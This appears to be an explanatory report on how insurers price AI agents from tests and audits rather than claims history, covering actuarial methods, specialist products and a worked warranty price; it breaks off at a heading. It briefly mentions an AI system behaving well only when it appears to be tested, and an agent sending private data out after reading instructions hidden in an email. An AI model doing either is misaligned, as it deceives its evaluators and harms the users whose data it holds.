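# Underwriting AI Agents on Technical Evidence Instead of Loss History

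## How do insurers set a price, and why are past losses a poor guide for AI agents?

Underwriters decide whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. In most kinds of insurance, they rely on loss history, the record of past claims and what they cost. AI agents have little loss history. These are AI systems that plan and take actions with real effects, such as placing orders, moving money or changing software, with little or no human approval of each step. Few claims involving them have been settled, and those that are settled often concern versions no longer in use. Some specialist insurers therefore price cover from technical evidence, meaning tests, audits, certificates, design documents and operating logs.

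### From expected loss to premium

Unlike a manufacturer, an insurer must set a price before it knows what its product will cost. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for actuaries (the specialists who calculate insurance prices), starts from an equation in which the premium equals the sum of losses, the expense of handling claims, other expenses such as commissions and taxes, and profit.

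"Losses" here means expected loss, the probability of a loss times its average cost, summed over the period of cover. Actuaries usually split it into frequency, the number of claims per unit of exposure, and severity, the average cost of a claim. The unit of exposure depends on the type of insurance and can be a house for a year, a car for a year, or a hundred dollars of payroll. In *Credibility*, Mahler and Dean (2001) give the example of 200 cars with $80,000 of claims in a year, or $400 per car-year, which actuaries call the pure premium.

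The same arithmetic works for an AI agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an underwriter expects a company's customer-service agent to cause one claim in 50 years of cover, a frequency of 2% a year, at an average cost of $500,000. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, and handling claims adds perhaps $1,000. If commissions, taxes and overheads take 25% of the premium and profit takes 10%, the remaining 65% has to cover $11,000, so the premium is $11,000 divided by 0.65, or about $16,900.

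The profit term pays for capital. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reserves, which cover expected claims, from risk capital, which absorbs losses beyond them. Regulators typically require enough capital to survive a year of losses expected only once in 200 years. Investors who supply that capital expect a return, as the textbook chapter *Premium Foundations* explains, and policyholders pay it through their premiums. Two groups of policies with the same expected loss can have different prices because the group whose losses vary more requires more capital.

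Uncertainty about the estimate can also raise the price. If the true frequency in the example is 5% rather than 2%, the expected loss is $25,000, well above the premium. An underwriter who cannot rule this out adds a margin, lowers the maximum payout or declines the business. The American actuarial profession's statement of principles, quoted in IRMI's *Fair Premiums, Risk Margins, and Solvency Considerations in Commercial Insurance Pricing*, defines a rate as "an estimate of the expected value of future costs", so past claims matter to a price only as evidence about those costs.

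### Who carries the risk, and who knows about it

The cover comes in two broad forms. Liability cover pays claims by others for harm the policyholder's system caused. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as when a coding agent deletes a production database.

Several firms may share the work and risk of one policy. The insurer issues it and is liable for the claims. A managing general agent (MGA) selects and prices risks on behalf of insurers, who carry most or all of the losses. MGAs are common in new lines of business, where insurers lack specialists. A reinsurer insures the insurers, either for a whole class of policies or for one large risk. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers pass about half of all cyber insurance premiums to reinsurers. When an MGA relies on technical evidence, its staff read the test report, but other firms bear most of the loss if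 the report is misleading.

Policyholders also know things about their own agents that none of these firms know, which creates two classic insurance problems. The first is adverse selection, in which the worst risks tend to buy the most cover because the insurer cannot tell risks apart. Trout and colleagues describe two voice agents that give customers financial advice and look alike from outside, though only one has strong output filters and human oversight. If the insurer charges both companies the same average price, the careful company overpays and may go without cover. The careless one buys cover, the insurer's losses exceed its forecast, and the price rises for the remaining policyholders.

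Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk once someone else bears the cost. A company might have a clerk review every large refund its AI agent proposes, then drop the review after buying a policy that covers mistaken refunds. Insurers counter this partly with deductibles, which make the policyholder pay the first part of each loss. A claims record reveals both problems only after the losses have happened.

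### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose an agent's owner has had no claims. How much should the price fall? Actuaries answer with credibility theory. The textbook chapter *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* notes that several insurance laws and regulations require the method. Mahler and Dean give the basic formula:

Estimate = Z × (the policyholder's own record) + (1 − Z) × (other information)

The weight Z runs from zero to one. In the most widely taught version, Z = n/(n+k), where n is the number of years observed. The constant k is how much one policyholder's results vary from year to year by luck, divided by how much true claim rates vary between policyholders. When luck causes most of the variation, k is large and a policyholder's own record gets little weight.

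The earlier estimate was one claim per 50 policy-years, or 2% a year. If claims arrive at random at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the variance due to luck equals the mean, 0.02. If the true rates of different policyholders have a standard deviation of two percentage points, their variance is 0.0004, and k is 0.02/0.0004, or 50. After ten years without a claim, Z is 10/(10 + 50), or one sixth, and the new estimate is five sixths of 2%, about 1.7%.

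| Policy-years without a claim | Weight on the record (Z) | New estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2% | 1.96% |
| 10 | 17% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 80% | 0.4% |

The estimate barely moves because good and mediocre risks are both likely to go ten years without a claim. A policyholder with a true rate of 2% has an 82% chance of doing so, and one with a true rate of 5% has a 61% chance. A single claim in those ten years would have raised the estimate to 3.3%, twice the claim-free figure. Mahler and Dean show that when the true rates follow a gamma distribution, a common assumption for this purpose, the formula gives exactly the same answer as Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

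The result depends on k. If true rates vary more widely, with a standard deviation of four points, k falls to 12.5 and the same ten years bring the estimate down to 1.1%. AI agents may well vary that much, but an actuary would normally estimate k from the claims of many policyholders, and for AI agents those claims are mostly missing. The calculation also assumes that the claim rate stays the same, so that year one is evidence about year eleven, but nobody runs the same AI agent for ten years.

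Pooling policyholders helps, but it takes many of them. Mahler and Dean report a common standard of 1,082 claims for relying on claims data alone. That many claims gives a 90% chance that the observed frequency is within 5% of the true one. For home insurance with 0.04 claims a year per house, reaching the standard takes about 27,000 house-years. At 0.02 claims a year per policy, it takes about 54,000 policy-years. Estimating the average cost of a claim takes even more data when costs vary widely. If the standard deviation of claim costs is three times the mean, it takes about 9,700 claims, nine times as many.

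An insurer gives the "other information" whatever weight it does not give the record. In car insurance, that information is the claims of similar drivers. AI agents have no comparable class with a long record, and technical evidence is the main candidate to use instead.

### Why AI claims are few, hidden and soon out of date

The public record of AI losses is small. Trout and colleagues found 173 lawsuits over generative or frontier AI from 2023 to 2025 in a database kept at George Washington University. They also cite a much higher count from the press of some 800 suits by American consumers in 2025, up 140% from the year before. But a lawsuit is an allegation, and many end in private settlements whose cost never becomes public. Public incident databases rarely give a dollar figure. Some failures go unnoticed for a while because an agent that goes wrong often keeps running and producing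 plausible but false results.

Insurers pay for many AI-related losses without recording them as such. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that the same event can fit several older kinds of policy. An invented legal citation may look like professional negligence, a corrupted data source like a cyber intrusion, and a faked video of an executive like ordinary fraud. Insurers call it silent coverage when a policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. Trout and colleagues estimate that such policies held over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. An insurer may already hold useful AI claims without being able to find them. Many insurers are now adding AI exclusions to these policies, which removes the ambiguity but also cuts off a source of future data.

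Even well-labelled claims would be hard to average. Two agents can run on the same underlying model and fail in different ways, depending on their instructions, filters and tools. The setting matters as much. An agent that trades at a brokerage can cause losses that an agent summarising documents at a law firm cannot, although both may hold the same certificate. Trout and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar capability and age. The results differed greatly between companies, apparently because of the safeguards each had installed. An industry-wide average would overcharge some policyholders and undercharge others, which can lead to adverse selection.

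AI agents also change faster than claims settle. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that coding agents can complete without human help is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold over a one-year policy. Lawsuits often take months or years to resolve, and Werner and Modlin warn that an insurer may not know the final cost of a group of policies for many years. By the time the cost of a loss is known, the policyholder has probably changed the model, its tools and the work it does. Task length measures capability, however, and doesn't directly show how often agents fail. A newer agent may make fewer mistakes on routine work while its owner trusts it with work where mistakes cost more. An underwriter can't tell from old claims which effect is larger.

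Past losses are more useful for estimating the severity of AI losses than their frequency. Trout and colleagues argue that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal exposure as an employee who does so, and that the same holds for data breaches, bad financial advice and defamation. Decades of ordinary claims can therefore help insurers estimate what familiar kinds of AI mistakes will cost. Those claims are less useful for the largest losses, where the amounts at stake seem to be rising. In 2022, the typical case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results, alleging tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts, and wrongful-death suits against AI companies were growing in number. Older claims are also a poor guide to accumulation risk, the chance that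 one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once.

### Incidents per unit of use

Road safety can be measured in deaths per mile driven, which corrects for growth in traffic. Trout and colleagues tried to build a similar measure for AI from public data. The analysis comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, which has a commercial interest in this market.

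The incident index averages four series: reports in the AI Incident Database (a public collection drawn largely from the media), enforcement figures from OpenAI, similar figures from Anthropic, and lawsuits. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models, which is counted twice. Each series is measured against its own 2023 level where the data allow. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. This ratio also fell in 44 of 45 recalculations that each left out one or two series. In the exception, the incident index used only the OpenAI and Anthropic figures, which include very little data for 2023.

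The paper calls its result directional rather than definitive and lists substantial limitations. It has only three annual data points, and its incident index mixes harms that occurred with misuse that companies blocked and allegations in court. Most of the usage data concern consumers, while the insurance is for businesses, which have strong reasons to keep failures quiet. The paper also suggests that under-reporting may grow as AI becomes routine and single incidents lose their news value, which would make the ratio fall even if agents failed as often as before. The only comparison that takes both figures from one company shows a much weaker result. OpenAI's enforcement figures rose 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only 12.5%, though better detection may have inflated the enforcement figures.

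The larger gap for pricing is that the index gives no absolute failure rate and no costs. If the average incident became five times as expensive over the same period, the expected loss per unit of use would be roughly unchanged. The authors conclude more narrowly that premiums should depend on how much a company uses AI, not only on its revenue or headcount.

Technical evidence avoids the delay, since an underwriter can have the policyholder's current agent tested before the policy begins. But it may not show rare or strategic failures any better than claims do. A test covers a limited number of tasks, so it may miss a costly failure that happens once in a million. It may also miss strategic failures, in which the system behaves well only when it appears to be under test. It is also unclear how much of the evidence an underwriter can verify, since most of it comes from companies that want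 a low premium.

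## Who insures AI on technical evidence, and what do the policies cover?

Insurers and MGAs sell two main products based on technical evidence, performance warranties and liability cover. A performance warranty is a promise that an AI system will meet a stated measure, such as an error rate, with compensation if it does not. The vendor usually makes this promise to its customers, and an insurer backs it. Liability cover pays claims by people the system has harmed. The German reinsurer Munich Re has backed performance warranties since 2018, while most AI-specific liability cover dates from 2025 or later.

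### Why a warranty needs less evidence

A warranty suits systems whose answers someone can later check. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Dennis Bertram, head of AI underwriting at the Bermuda-based insurer Mosaic, gives three examples. A vendor might promise that a property-valuation model comes within 10% of the sale price, that a quality-control system finds 95% of defects, or that a fraud detector catches 98% of fraudulent transactions. Houses eventually sell and most frauds come to light, so the vendor can compare old predictions with what happened, and Mosaic asks for that comparison before it offers cover.

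Past cases can give the underwriter a lot of data. If a detector misses 2% of frauds, the underwriter needs about 54,000 past frauds to see 1,082 misses, the number of events that meets the actuaries' standard. A large payments company may well have that many on file. A liability insurer facing a 2% chance of a claim each year would need about 54,000 years of cover to reach the same standard. A warranty can also fix the cost of a miss in advance, for example at the value of the transaction.

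A liability underwriter has more to estimate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a customer-service agent handles 100,000 conversations a year and gives a wrong answer in 1% of them. The company faces one claim a year if one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to a claim, but one every 50 years if only one in 50,000 does. A test can measure the 1% error rate closely, but the underwriter's estimate of claim frequency could still be off by a factor of 50. The underwriter must also estimate legal costs and what a court would award.

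The buyer of a warranty gets narrower protection in return. A detector can catch 98.5% of frauds, miss the largest one of the year and still meet a 98% guarantee. Some guarantees are stricter. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a vendor that promises to catch every fraudulent transaction, where the insurer pays the loss on any the vendor misses.

Warranties also fit many AI agents poorly. An agent that answers email, books travel and changes customer records does many different tasks, and often nobody determines afterwards what the right action would have been. Companies that deploy such agents are therefore more likely to need liability cover, which is harder to price.

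### Munich Re and Mosaic

Munich Re issued its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detects fraud, and now sells AI insurance under the name aiSure. One version backs a vendor's guarantee to its customers. Another pays a company for its own losses when an AI system it uses underperforms, for example when a carmaker's inspection system lets through more faulty cars than the agreed rate allows. Neither version requires the policyholder to show that anyone was legally at fault. aiSure also includes liability cover for lawsuits over discrimination and over generated images that resemble copyrighted ones.

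Public descriptions suggest that Munich Re limits its exposure through both testing and contract terms. According to Leung and colleagues, the premium rises with usage, each guarantee has its own limit, and regular reporting lets Munich Re notice a cluster of failures early. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that Munich Re itself evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool that it insures.

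On 27 February 2026, Munich Re and Mosaic launched a joint product for AI developers and vendors, with limits of up to 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mixides (2026) reported in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* that Mosaic's cyber specialists underwrite and sell the policies, while Munich Re supplies analytics and technical expertise. The policy pays when the model misses its agreed performance standard, so insurers can settle claims using measured data, without a long investigation. Outages, data breaches and negligent deployment are still left to cyber insurance and technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O), which covers technology firms against claims over faulty work.

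Bertram told The Royal Gazette that there is already claims experience with this type of cover, but he gave no figures. Much of that experience probably concerns models that repeatedly make one kind of prediction, so even if Munich Re published it, it would be weaker evidence about agents that choose among many possible actions.

### Armilla's move from warranties to liability

Armilla, a Canadian company, started with warranties and then moved into liability insurance. In 2023 it joined the accelerator programme of Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where separate insurers, called syndicates, share risks. According to *Armilla AI*, published by Lloyd's, the company designed an AI product warranty and a liability policy during the programme. In 2024 Armilla became a Lloyd's coverholder, which lets it issue policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers. Chaucer, one of those insurers, sponsored the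 application and worked with Armilla on the warranty.

In April 2025, Chaucer (2025) announced a liability policy with Armilla for American companies, with Chaucer as lead insurer. It covered legal defence costs and claims arising from hallucinations (false or misleading outputs), model drift (declining performance over time) and other departures from expected behaviour. A test could measure most of these failures.

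In January 2026, Armilla raised its maximum limit to $25 million per organisation and began offering what it calls "all risks" cover (Armilla, 2026). The policy now covers defamation, leaks of confidential data, damage to other people's property and investigations under AI laws. It also covers agent failures, which include incorrect decisions, improper use of tools and errors in passing a case to a human. An accuracy test gives little information about several of these risks. An underwriter can count how often an agent discloses private data in a simulation, but can't use that count to predict how a regulator will respond if the agent discloses a real customer's data.

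Armilla says it can underwrite AI without years of claims data. Its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told a trade publication that the company's tests across many industries and uses show both how likely a system is to fail and what the resulting losses could be (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*). By January 2026, the company reported more than 500 evaluations. The claim about failure rates is plausible for systems similar to those Armilla has tested, but the claim about losses is harder to accept without published results, because losses also depend on customers, contracts and courts.

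In February 2026, Chaucer and Armilla combined their policies in a product called Vanguard AI. Chaucer covers cyber attacks and technology failures up to $10 million, and Armilla's policy covers AI liability with a separate aggregate limit of $25 million or more, the most it pays for all claims together. Many incidents involve both kinds of risk. If an intruder altered an AI sales agent's instructions and the agent then made false promises to customers, each insurer could argue that the other should pay. Armilla (2026) described rules, agreed in advance, that divide such a claim according to the harm done. According to Armilla, the insurers behind its policy include Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex.

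### AIUC and the ElevenLabs policy

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) built its business around agents from the start. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and planned to supply a safety standard, audits against it and liability cover. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes audits that try to make an agent hallucinate, leak data or act dangerously, and insurance prices that reflect how safe the system is. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, compares this pricing to cheaper car insurance for drivers whose cars have airbags. According to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, the policies cover up to $50 million in losses, which is twice Armilla's standard limit.

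The first known policy tied to the AIUC-1 standard went to ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, in February 2026. It covers what the company's voice agents do when customers deploy them for support, sales and scheduling. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. ElevenLabs said "leading insurers" offered the cover because of the certificate.

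The announcement left out the names of those insurers and the limit, and AIUC did not name its insurance partners at its launch either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which company accepted the certificate as evidence or how much money it put at risk. The limit matters because ElevenLabs' platform runs over three million agents, so even AIUC's $50 million maximum would come to about $17 per agent. That maximum would be ample for scattered mistakes, but it might not be enough if a flaw in the shared platform affected many customers at once.

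### Testudo, which prices from lawsuits

Testudo, another MGA with Lloyd's backing, also insures AI liability but uses different evidence. Its software scans American court records to find the sources of legal claims over AI. Its database also includes regulatory developments and incidents, as categorized by Reinsurance News. George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive, told Ross (2026) that Testudo can give a quote within an hour. That leaves little time to test the customer's own system, and he said the quote is based on "high-level factors" about the customer's model provider, its use of AI and its wider business.

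Testudo's policy covers claims by others over AI-generated outputs, including legal costs and damages. It is a claims-made policy, which means it covers claims brought during the policy period. When Testudo began selling it in January 2026, the limit was $8.5 million, according to Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s*. Atrium and QBE later joined Apollo in backing the policy, which raised the limit to $9.25 million.

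Unlike tests, lawsuits show who sues, over what and under which laws. Testudo's data record a 137% increase in generative AI litigation in a year. But court records give no failure rate, because they leave out similar systems that ran without trouble. Two companies that use the same model for the same purpose might also get similar quotes even if one has much better safeguards. Testudo's insurers say it offers clients risk scores and reports, which may reveal some of those differences.

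### Newer and larger insurers

Harbor, a San Francisco company, launched publicly in October 2026 with $10 million from investors. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges from Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), its software lists a customer's AI agents, measures the risk of each and blocks decisions that break the customer's own rules. It reassesses an agent whenever its model, tools or data change. Harbor then insures the remaining risk. Co-founder Jesús Santos argues that a one-off assessment is useless at the current pace of change.

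A certificate may describe an agent that has since changed, a weakness that continuous measurement would address. It would also give the insurer a record of blocked decisions and near misses long before any claim settles. But Harbor did not include a policy limit or name an insurer in its launch announcement, so it is unclear how much capital outsiders have committed based on the measurements. Klaimee, a startup in the Y Combinator accelerator, makes a similar offer, combining an evaluation and certificate with a financial guarantee and liability cover.

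Larger insurers have mostly added AI to existing policies. In October 2024, AXA XL added coverage to its cyber policy for corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU's AI Act. The coverage applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not to those that use services such as ChatGPT. According to CSIS, insurers make this kind of restriction because an underwriter can check the training data and controls of a company that runs its own model. When a company rents a model, often neither the company nor the underwriter can inspect it.

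CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Underwriters at Beazley, another specialist, ask structured questions about how an applicant governs its AI and make the answers a condition of cover. Questionnaires are cheaper than tests, but they depend on what the applicant knows and is willing to report.

| Product | Launch | What it mainly covers | Highest published limit | Insurers |
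|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | Missed performance targets, with some liability cover | Varies | Munich Re |
| Mosaic and aiSure | February 2026 | Missed performance targets | 15 million (euros, US or Canadian dollars) | Mosaic, in partnership with Munich Re |
| Armilla liability | April 2025 | Claims by others | $25 million | Chaucer, Axis Capital, Convex and others |
| Vanguard AI | February 2026 | Claims by others, plus cyber and technology failures | $25 million or more for AI, $10 million for the rest | Chaucer, plus Armilla's insurers |
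| AIUC | July 2025 | Claims by others over agents | $50 million | Not named at launch |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Claims by others over AI outputs | $9.25 million | Apollo, Atrium, QBE |
| Harbor | October 2026 | Losses caused by agents | Not announced | Not announced |

### What insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues made the widest comparison of these products, checking 55 AI threats, from hallucination to rogue agents, against 26 insurance products, policy additions and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged from public material whether the product covered the threat, excluded it, left its coverage ambiguous or did not address it. They used language models to find sources and check consistency, but made the final decisions themselves and settled disagreements by discussion.

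Insurers had taken no visible position on 969 combinations, the most common result. Of the 461 on which they had, 53% were covered, 28% were ambiguous and 20% were excluded. Hallucination and copyright infringement were among the best-covered threats. No product explicitly covered employees' unauthorised use of AI.

These figures are based on what insurers say in public. The coders counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, although the actual contract might contain conditions or exclusions that rule out a claim. Leung and colleagues therefore treat the share of cover as an upper bound and expect that a study of signed policies would find much less.

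The method also favours broad wording, because a general phrase such as "AI agent failure" could count as cover for many separate threats. AIUC's product received 44 out of 55 marks for cover, Armilla's liability policy 30 and Testudo's 22. Munich Re's aiSure received 12, although its numerical trigger may leave less room for dispute about whether to pay. A buyer who picked the product with the most marks could end up with wide but uncertain cover.

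Security researchers warn about any agent that can read private data, receive material from untrusted sources and communicate with the outside world. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, for example, and the agent may send the private data out. The study found no product that explicitly covered or excluded this combination, although several cover the attacks that exploit it. Leung and colleagues suggest that underwriters require a design change before insuring such an agent.

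Coverage also aligns poorly with reported incidents. A companion study by the same group matched the list of threats to 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may be missing from the incident data partly because gradual decline rarely makes the news. Drift is also easy to measure, which could explain why insurers were willing to cover it early.

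### The public claims record

As of early December 2026, no paid claims, loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) or premium volumes appear to be public for any of these products. Leung and colleagues found that none of the AI products they studied had published a loss triangle, the standard table showing how the cost of each year's claims changes as they settle. At the time, Armilla and AIUC had been selling liability cover for less than two years. Munich Re has a longer record but does not publish its losses for this line.

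The few public remarks about claims don't show how often specialist AI policies pay. Lewin-Smith told Insurance Times that Testudo's litigation data showed insurers in court for not paying AI-related claims, which suggests that disputes exist. Market forecasts can't replace premium figures either. Thaler cites a Deloitte estimate that AI insurance could reach $5 billion before 2032, while Kvist told Goldman to expect $500 billion by 2030.

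The absence of known claims is weak evidence that the prices are right. An MGA with 50 policies, each with a 2% chance of a claim in a year, expects one claim but has a 36% chance of none. If the true chance were 4% per policy, it would still have a 13% chance of none. Insurers may also have paid claims privately, since neither side usually has a reason to publicise them.

Low limits let insurers sell cover despite this uncertainty. If an underwriter misjudges an agent, a $25 million limit caps the damages the insurer pays on that policy, although many policies can still produce claims at once. Early cyber insurance in the late 1990s also offered narrow protection and very low limits. The largest AI losses already far exceed such limits. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025, though over pirated books rather than an agent's actions. CSIS reports that OpenAI's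 total cover is capped at roughly $300 million. Trout and colleagues argue that limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on shared incident data, standards and models of catastrophic loss.

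## How is a guarantee on a measured error rate priced?

An insurer that backs a performance warranty has to estimate how many errors the model will make during the policy and how likely that number is to exceed the guaranteed limit. Munich Re borrowed its approach from reinsurance, where a reinsurer often takes the risk that an insurer's claims will be higher than expected. In *Insuring AI* (2023), Jascha Prosiegel, who leads Munich Re's AI underwriting in North America, compares a model's predictions to an insurer's policies, because each has a small chance of causing a loss and the total is fairly predictable. Munich Re covers the errors above the expected number.

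The method requires data on a model's results but no explanation of how the model reaches them. Michael Berger, then head of the AI insurance team, said in Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance* that the method works for any "black box" model, provided the customer cooperates and is open about its system.

### Choosing the measure and the threshold

Munich Re and the vendor first agree on what to measure, what counts as an error and where the customer may use the model. Berger told Emerj, a research and media company, that Munich Re can't guarantee a model's performance outside the agreed uses.

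A useless system can score well on a single measure. For example, a fraud detector that flags every transaction catches 100% of frauds. The Viennese company raicoon (2023), whose software finds faults in solar plants, therefore guarantees, with Munich Re's backing, that it will both detect every fault and raise no false alarms.

An insurer can back a 100% guarantee on a model that it expects to make errors, but the price has to include all of those errors. In the podcast episode *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025), Munich Re underwriter Peter Bärnreuther said that raicoon's guarantee was easy to price because the company had plenty of data. The premium would have been different for a 99% guarantee, he said.

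The German company TWAICE, whose software estimates the health of electric-vehicle batteries from operating data, offers a guarantee with published figures. According to TWAICE's *Guaranteed performance or your money back*, a customer receives eight times what it paid TWAICE if an estimate is off by more than 2%. A Munich Re subsidiary backs the guarantee. The trade magazine Carrier Management described the payout as eight times the price of the battery, which would be far more, but TWAICE's announcement also bases the payout on the amount paid for the analytics.

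If 1% of customers received a bad estimate and claimed, payouts would come to 8% of TWAICE's revenue from the guaranteed service. If 12.5% did, payouts would equal all of that revenue. The insurer doesn't need to know how much a customer lost by replacing a battery too early or too late.

But customers have to discover an error before they can claim for it. TWAICE says there is a defined way to establish a battery's true condition, but Berger told Carrier Management that a manual test means removing the battery, which is slow, expensive and sometimes impossible. Customers may therefore never check many of the estimates. Claims would then stay low even if the software were less accurate than its tests suggested, and an insurer that priced later policies from those claims would charge too little.

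### Reviewing the model and its test results

Munich Re next examines how the vendor built and maintains the model, including its data, training, testing, monitoring and updates. It also examines the people or processes that label the right answers, because a change in labelling can move the measured error rate even if the model stays the same. If test cases were also in the training data, the model may have memorised them, in which case its error rate on new cases will be higher than the measured rate.

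The insurer bases a price on the test results only after that. According to Prosiegel, Munich Re looks at stress tests and at how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. An average can hide all three. Suppose a model made 30 errors in 2,000 test cases, split into five monthly batches of 400. Six errors in every batch would suggest a steady rate of 1.5%. Successive batches with 2, 3, 4, 8 and 13 errors have the same total, but the error rate in the last month is above 3%.

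Error rates on subsets matter because the mix of cases can change. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 cases were easy and produced 18 errors, a rate of 1%, while the 200 hard ones produced 12, a rate of 6%. If hard cases later make up 40% of the work instead of 10%, the overall error rate doubles from 1.5% to 3%, even though the model is no worse at either kind.

Subset results are less certain than the average because each rests on fewer cases. Twelve errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 10%. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much data separate guarantees need. If a model's true error rate is 5%, a test of 179 cases has an 80% chance of supporting a guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 10%. If the vendor wants guarantees for 50 groups that all hold at once, each group needs 450 cases, or 22,500 in total.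 The distance between the true rate and the threshold matters even more. At a true rate of 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 cases.

Stress tests expose the model to unusual conditions, such as poor lighting for a camera that inspects car parts. They can show that the error rate doubles in those conditions, but not how often the conditions will occur.

An insurer may also want to estimate the error rate on cases whose right answers it doesn't yet know. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024), written partly by Munich Re researchers, compares ways of estimating a classifier's error rate from its confidence. That confidence is often too high, so each method corrects it using cases with known answers. The method the paper proposes adds up the model's probabilities for each known case, from the most probable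 answer down to the correct one. The estimated chance of error on a new case is then roughly the share of known cases whose sum exceeds the model's confidence in its top answer for the new case. The researchers tested the methods on five image datasets, using 20% of the cases in each for the correction and the rest to check the estimates.

The companion paper, *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023), deals with models that predict a number, such as a price. Munich Re says it has methods that can price the risk that a model underperforms, automatically and in real time, and cites both papers. But the mathematical guarantee behind such methods assumes that new cases come from the same population as the known ones. If they don't, the price can be wrong.

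### A worked price

Suppose the model that made 30 errors in 2,000 test cases is about to make 10,000 decisions. The insurer promises to pay EUR 100 for each error above 200, a 2% error rate. These figures are invented, and only the number of decisions limits the payout.

At a rate of 1.5%, the model would make 150 errors, well below the limit. But after a test of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0% to 2.1%. A standard way to account for this uncertainty is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test. Bayes's theorem then gives a beta distribution for the true rate, with parameters 31 (the errors plus one) and 1,971 (the correct answers plus one). Its mean is 31/2,002, or 1.55%.

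The number of errors in the next 10,000 decisions then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. Its mean and variance are:

Mean = 10,000 × 0.01548 = 155

Variance = 10,000 × 0.01548 × 0.98452 × (12,002/2,003) = 913

The standard deviation is the square root of 913, about 30 errors. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12, while uncertainty about the true rate would produce about 28. (The squares of the two add up to the variance, apart from rounding.)

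There is a 7.3% chance of more than 200 errors. The excess over 200 averages 1.24 errors across all outcomes, so the expected payout is about EUR 124. Nearly all of this comes from uncertainty about the true error rate, because the test was small. If the insurer knew the true rate was 1.5%, the chance of any payout would be about 1 in 27,000. If the test had found the same rate with ten times the data, or 300 errors in 20,000 cases, the expected payout would be below EUR 1.

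The calculation treats errors as independent, but Munich Re's *aiSure* describes AI errors as systematic, meaning that a model keeps making the same mistake until someone corrects it. With 30 independent errors, the test estimates the error rate to within about 18% (one standard error). If the 30 errors had only three underlying causes, the margin would be about 58%, as with three independent errors.

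### Adding the chance of change

So far the example assumes that the next 10,000 cases resemble the test. Suppose instead there is a 5% chance that conditions change at the start of the policy and the error rate becomes 3%. The model would then make about 300 errors and the insurer would pay EUR 10,000. A 5% chance of that payout adds EUR 500 to the expected cost. In the other 95% of cases the expected payout is still EUR 124, which brings the total to about EUR 618. About four fifths of that total depends on the 5% estimate, which the insurer did not get from the test.

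More testing does little about this. The test with 20,000 cases removes almost all of the EUR 124 and none of the EUR 500.

The balance depends on where the parties set the limit:

| Guaranteed limit per 10,000 decisions | Expected payout if conditions stay the same | Expected payout with a 5% chance of a 3% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 155 errors | about EUR 1,200 | about EUR 1,900 |
| 200 errors | EUR 124 | EUR 618 |
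| 250 errors | under EUR 5 | about EUR 250 |

If the limit is set at 155 errors, the number the test predicts, the chance of change accounts for only about a third of the expected payout. Ordinary variation would trigger payments in nearly half of all policies, so the vendor would mostly be paying to insure against it. A vendor that wants protection only against serious underperformance will choose a higher limit, and the price will then depend almost entirely on the chance of change.

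The possibility of change also increases the capital the insurer needs. If this were its only policy, the payout expected once in 200 years would be about EUR 4,300 under stable conditions and about EUR 12,000 with the 5% chance of change. If expenses and profit take 35% of the premium, as in the earlier customer-service example, an expected payout of EUR 618 gives a premium of about EUR 950. A technical review would almost certainly cost more than that, so the method makes sense for contracts many times this size, or for a vendor that can spread the cost of one review over many customers.

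### What drift does to a price

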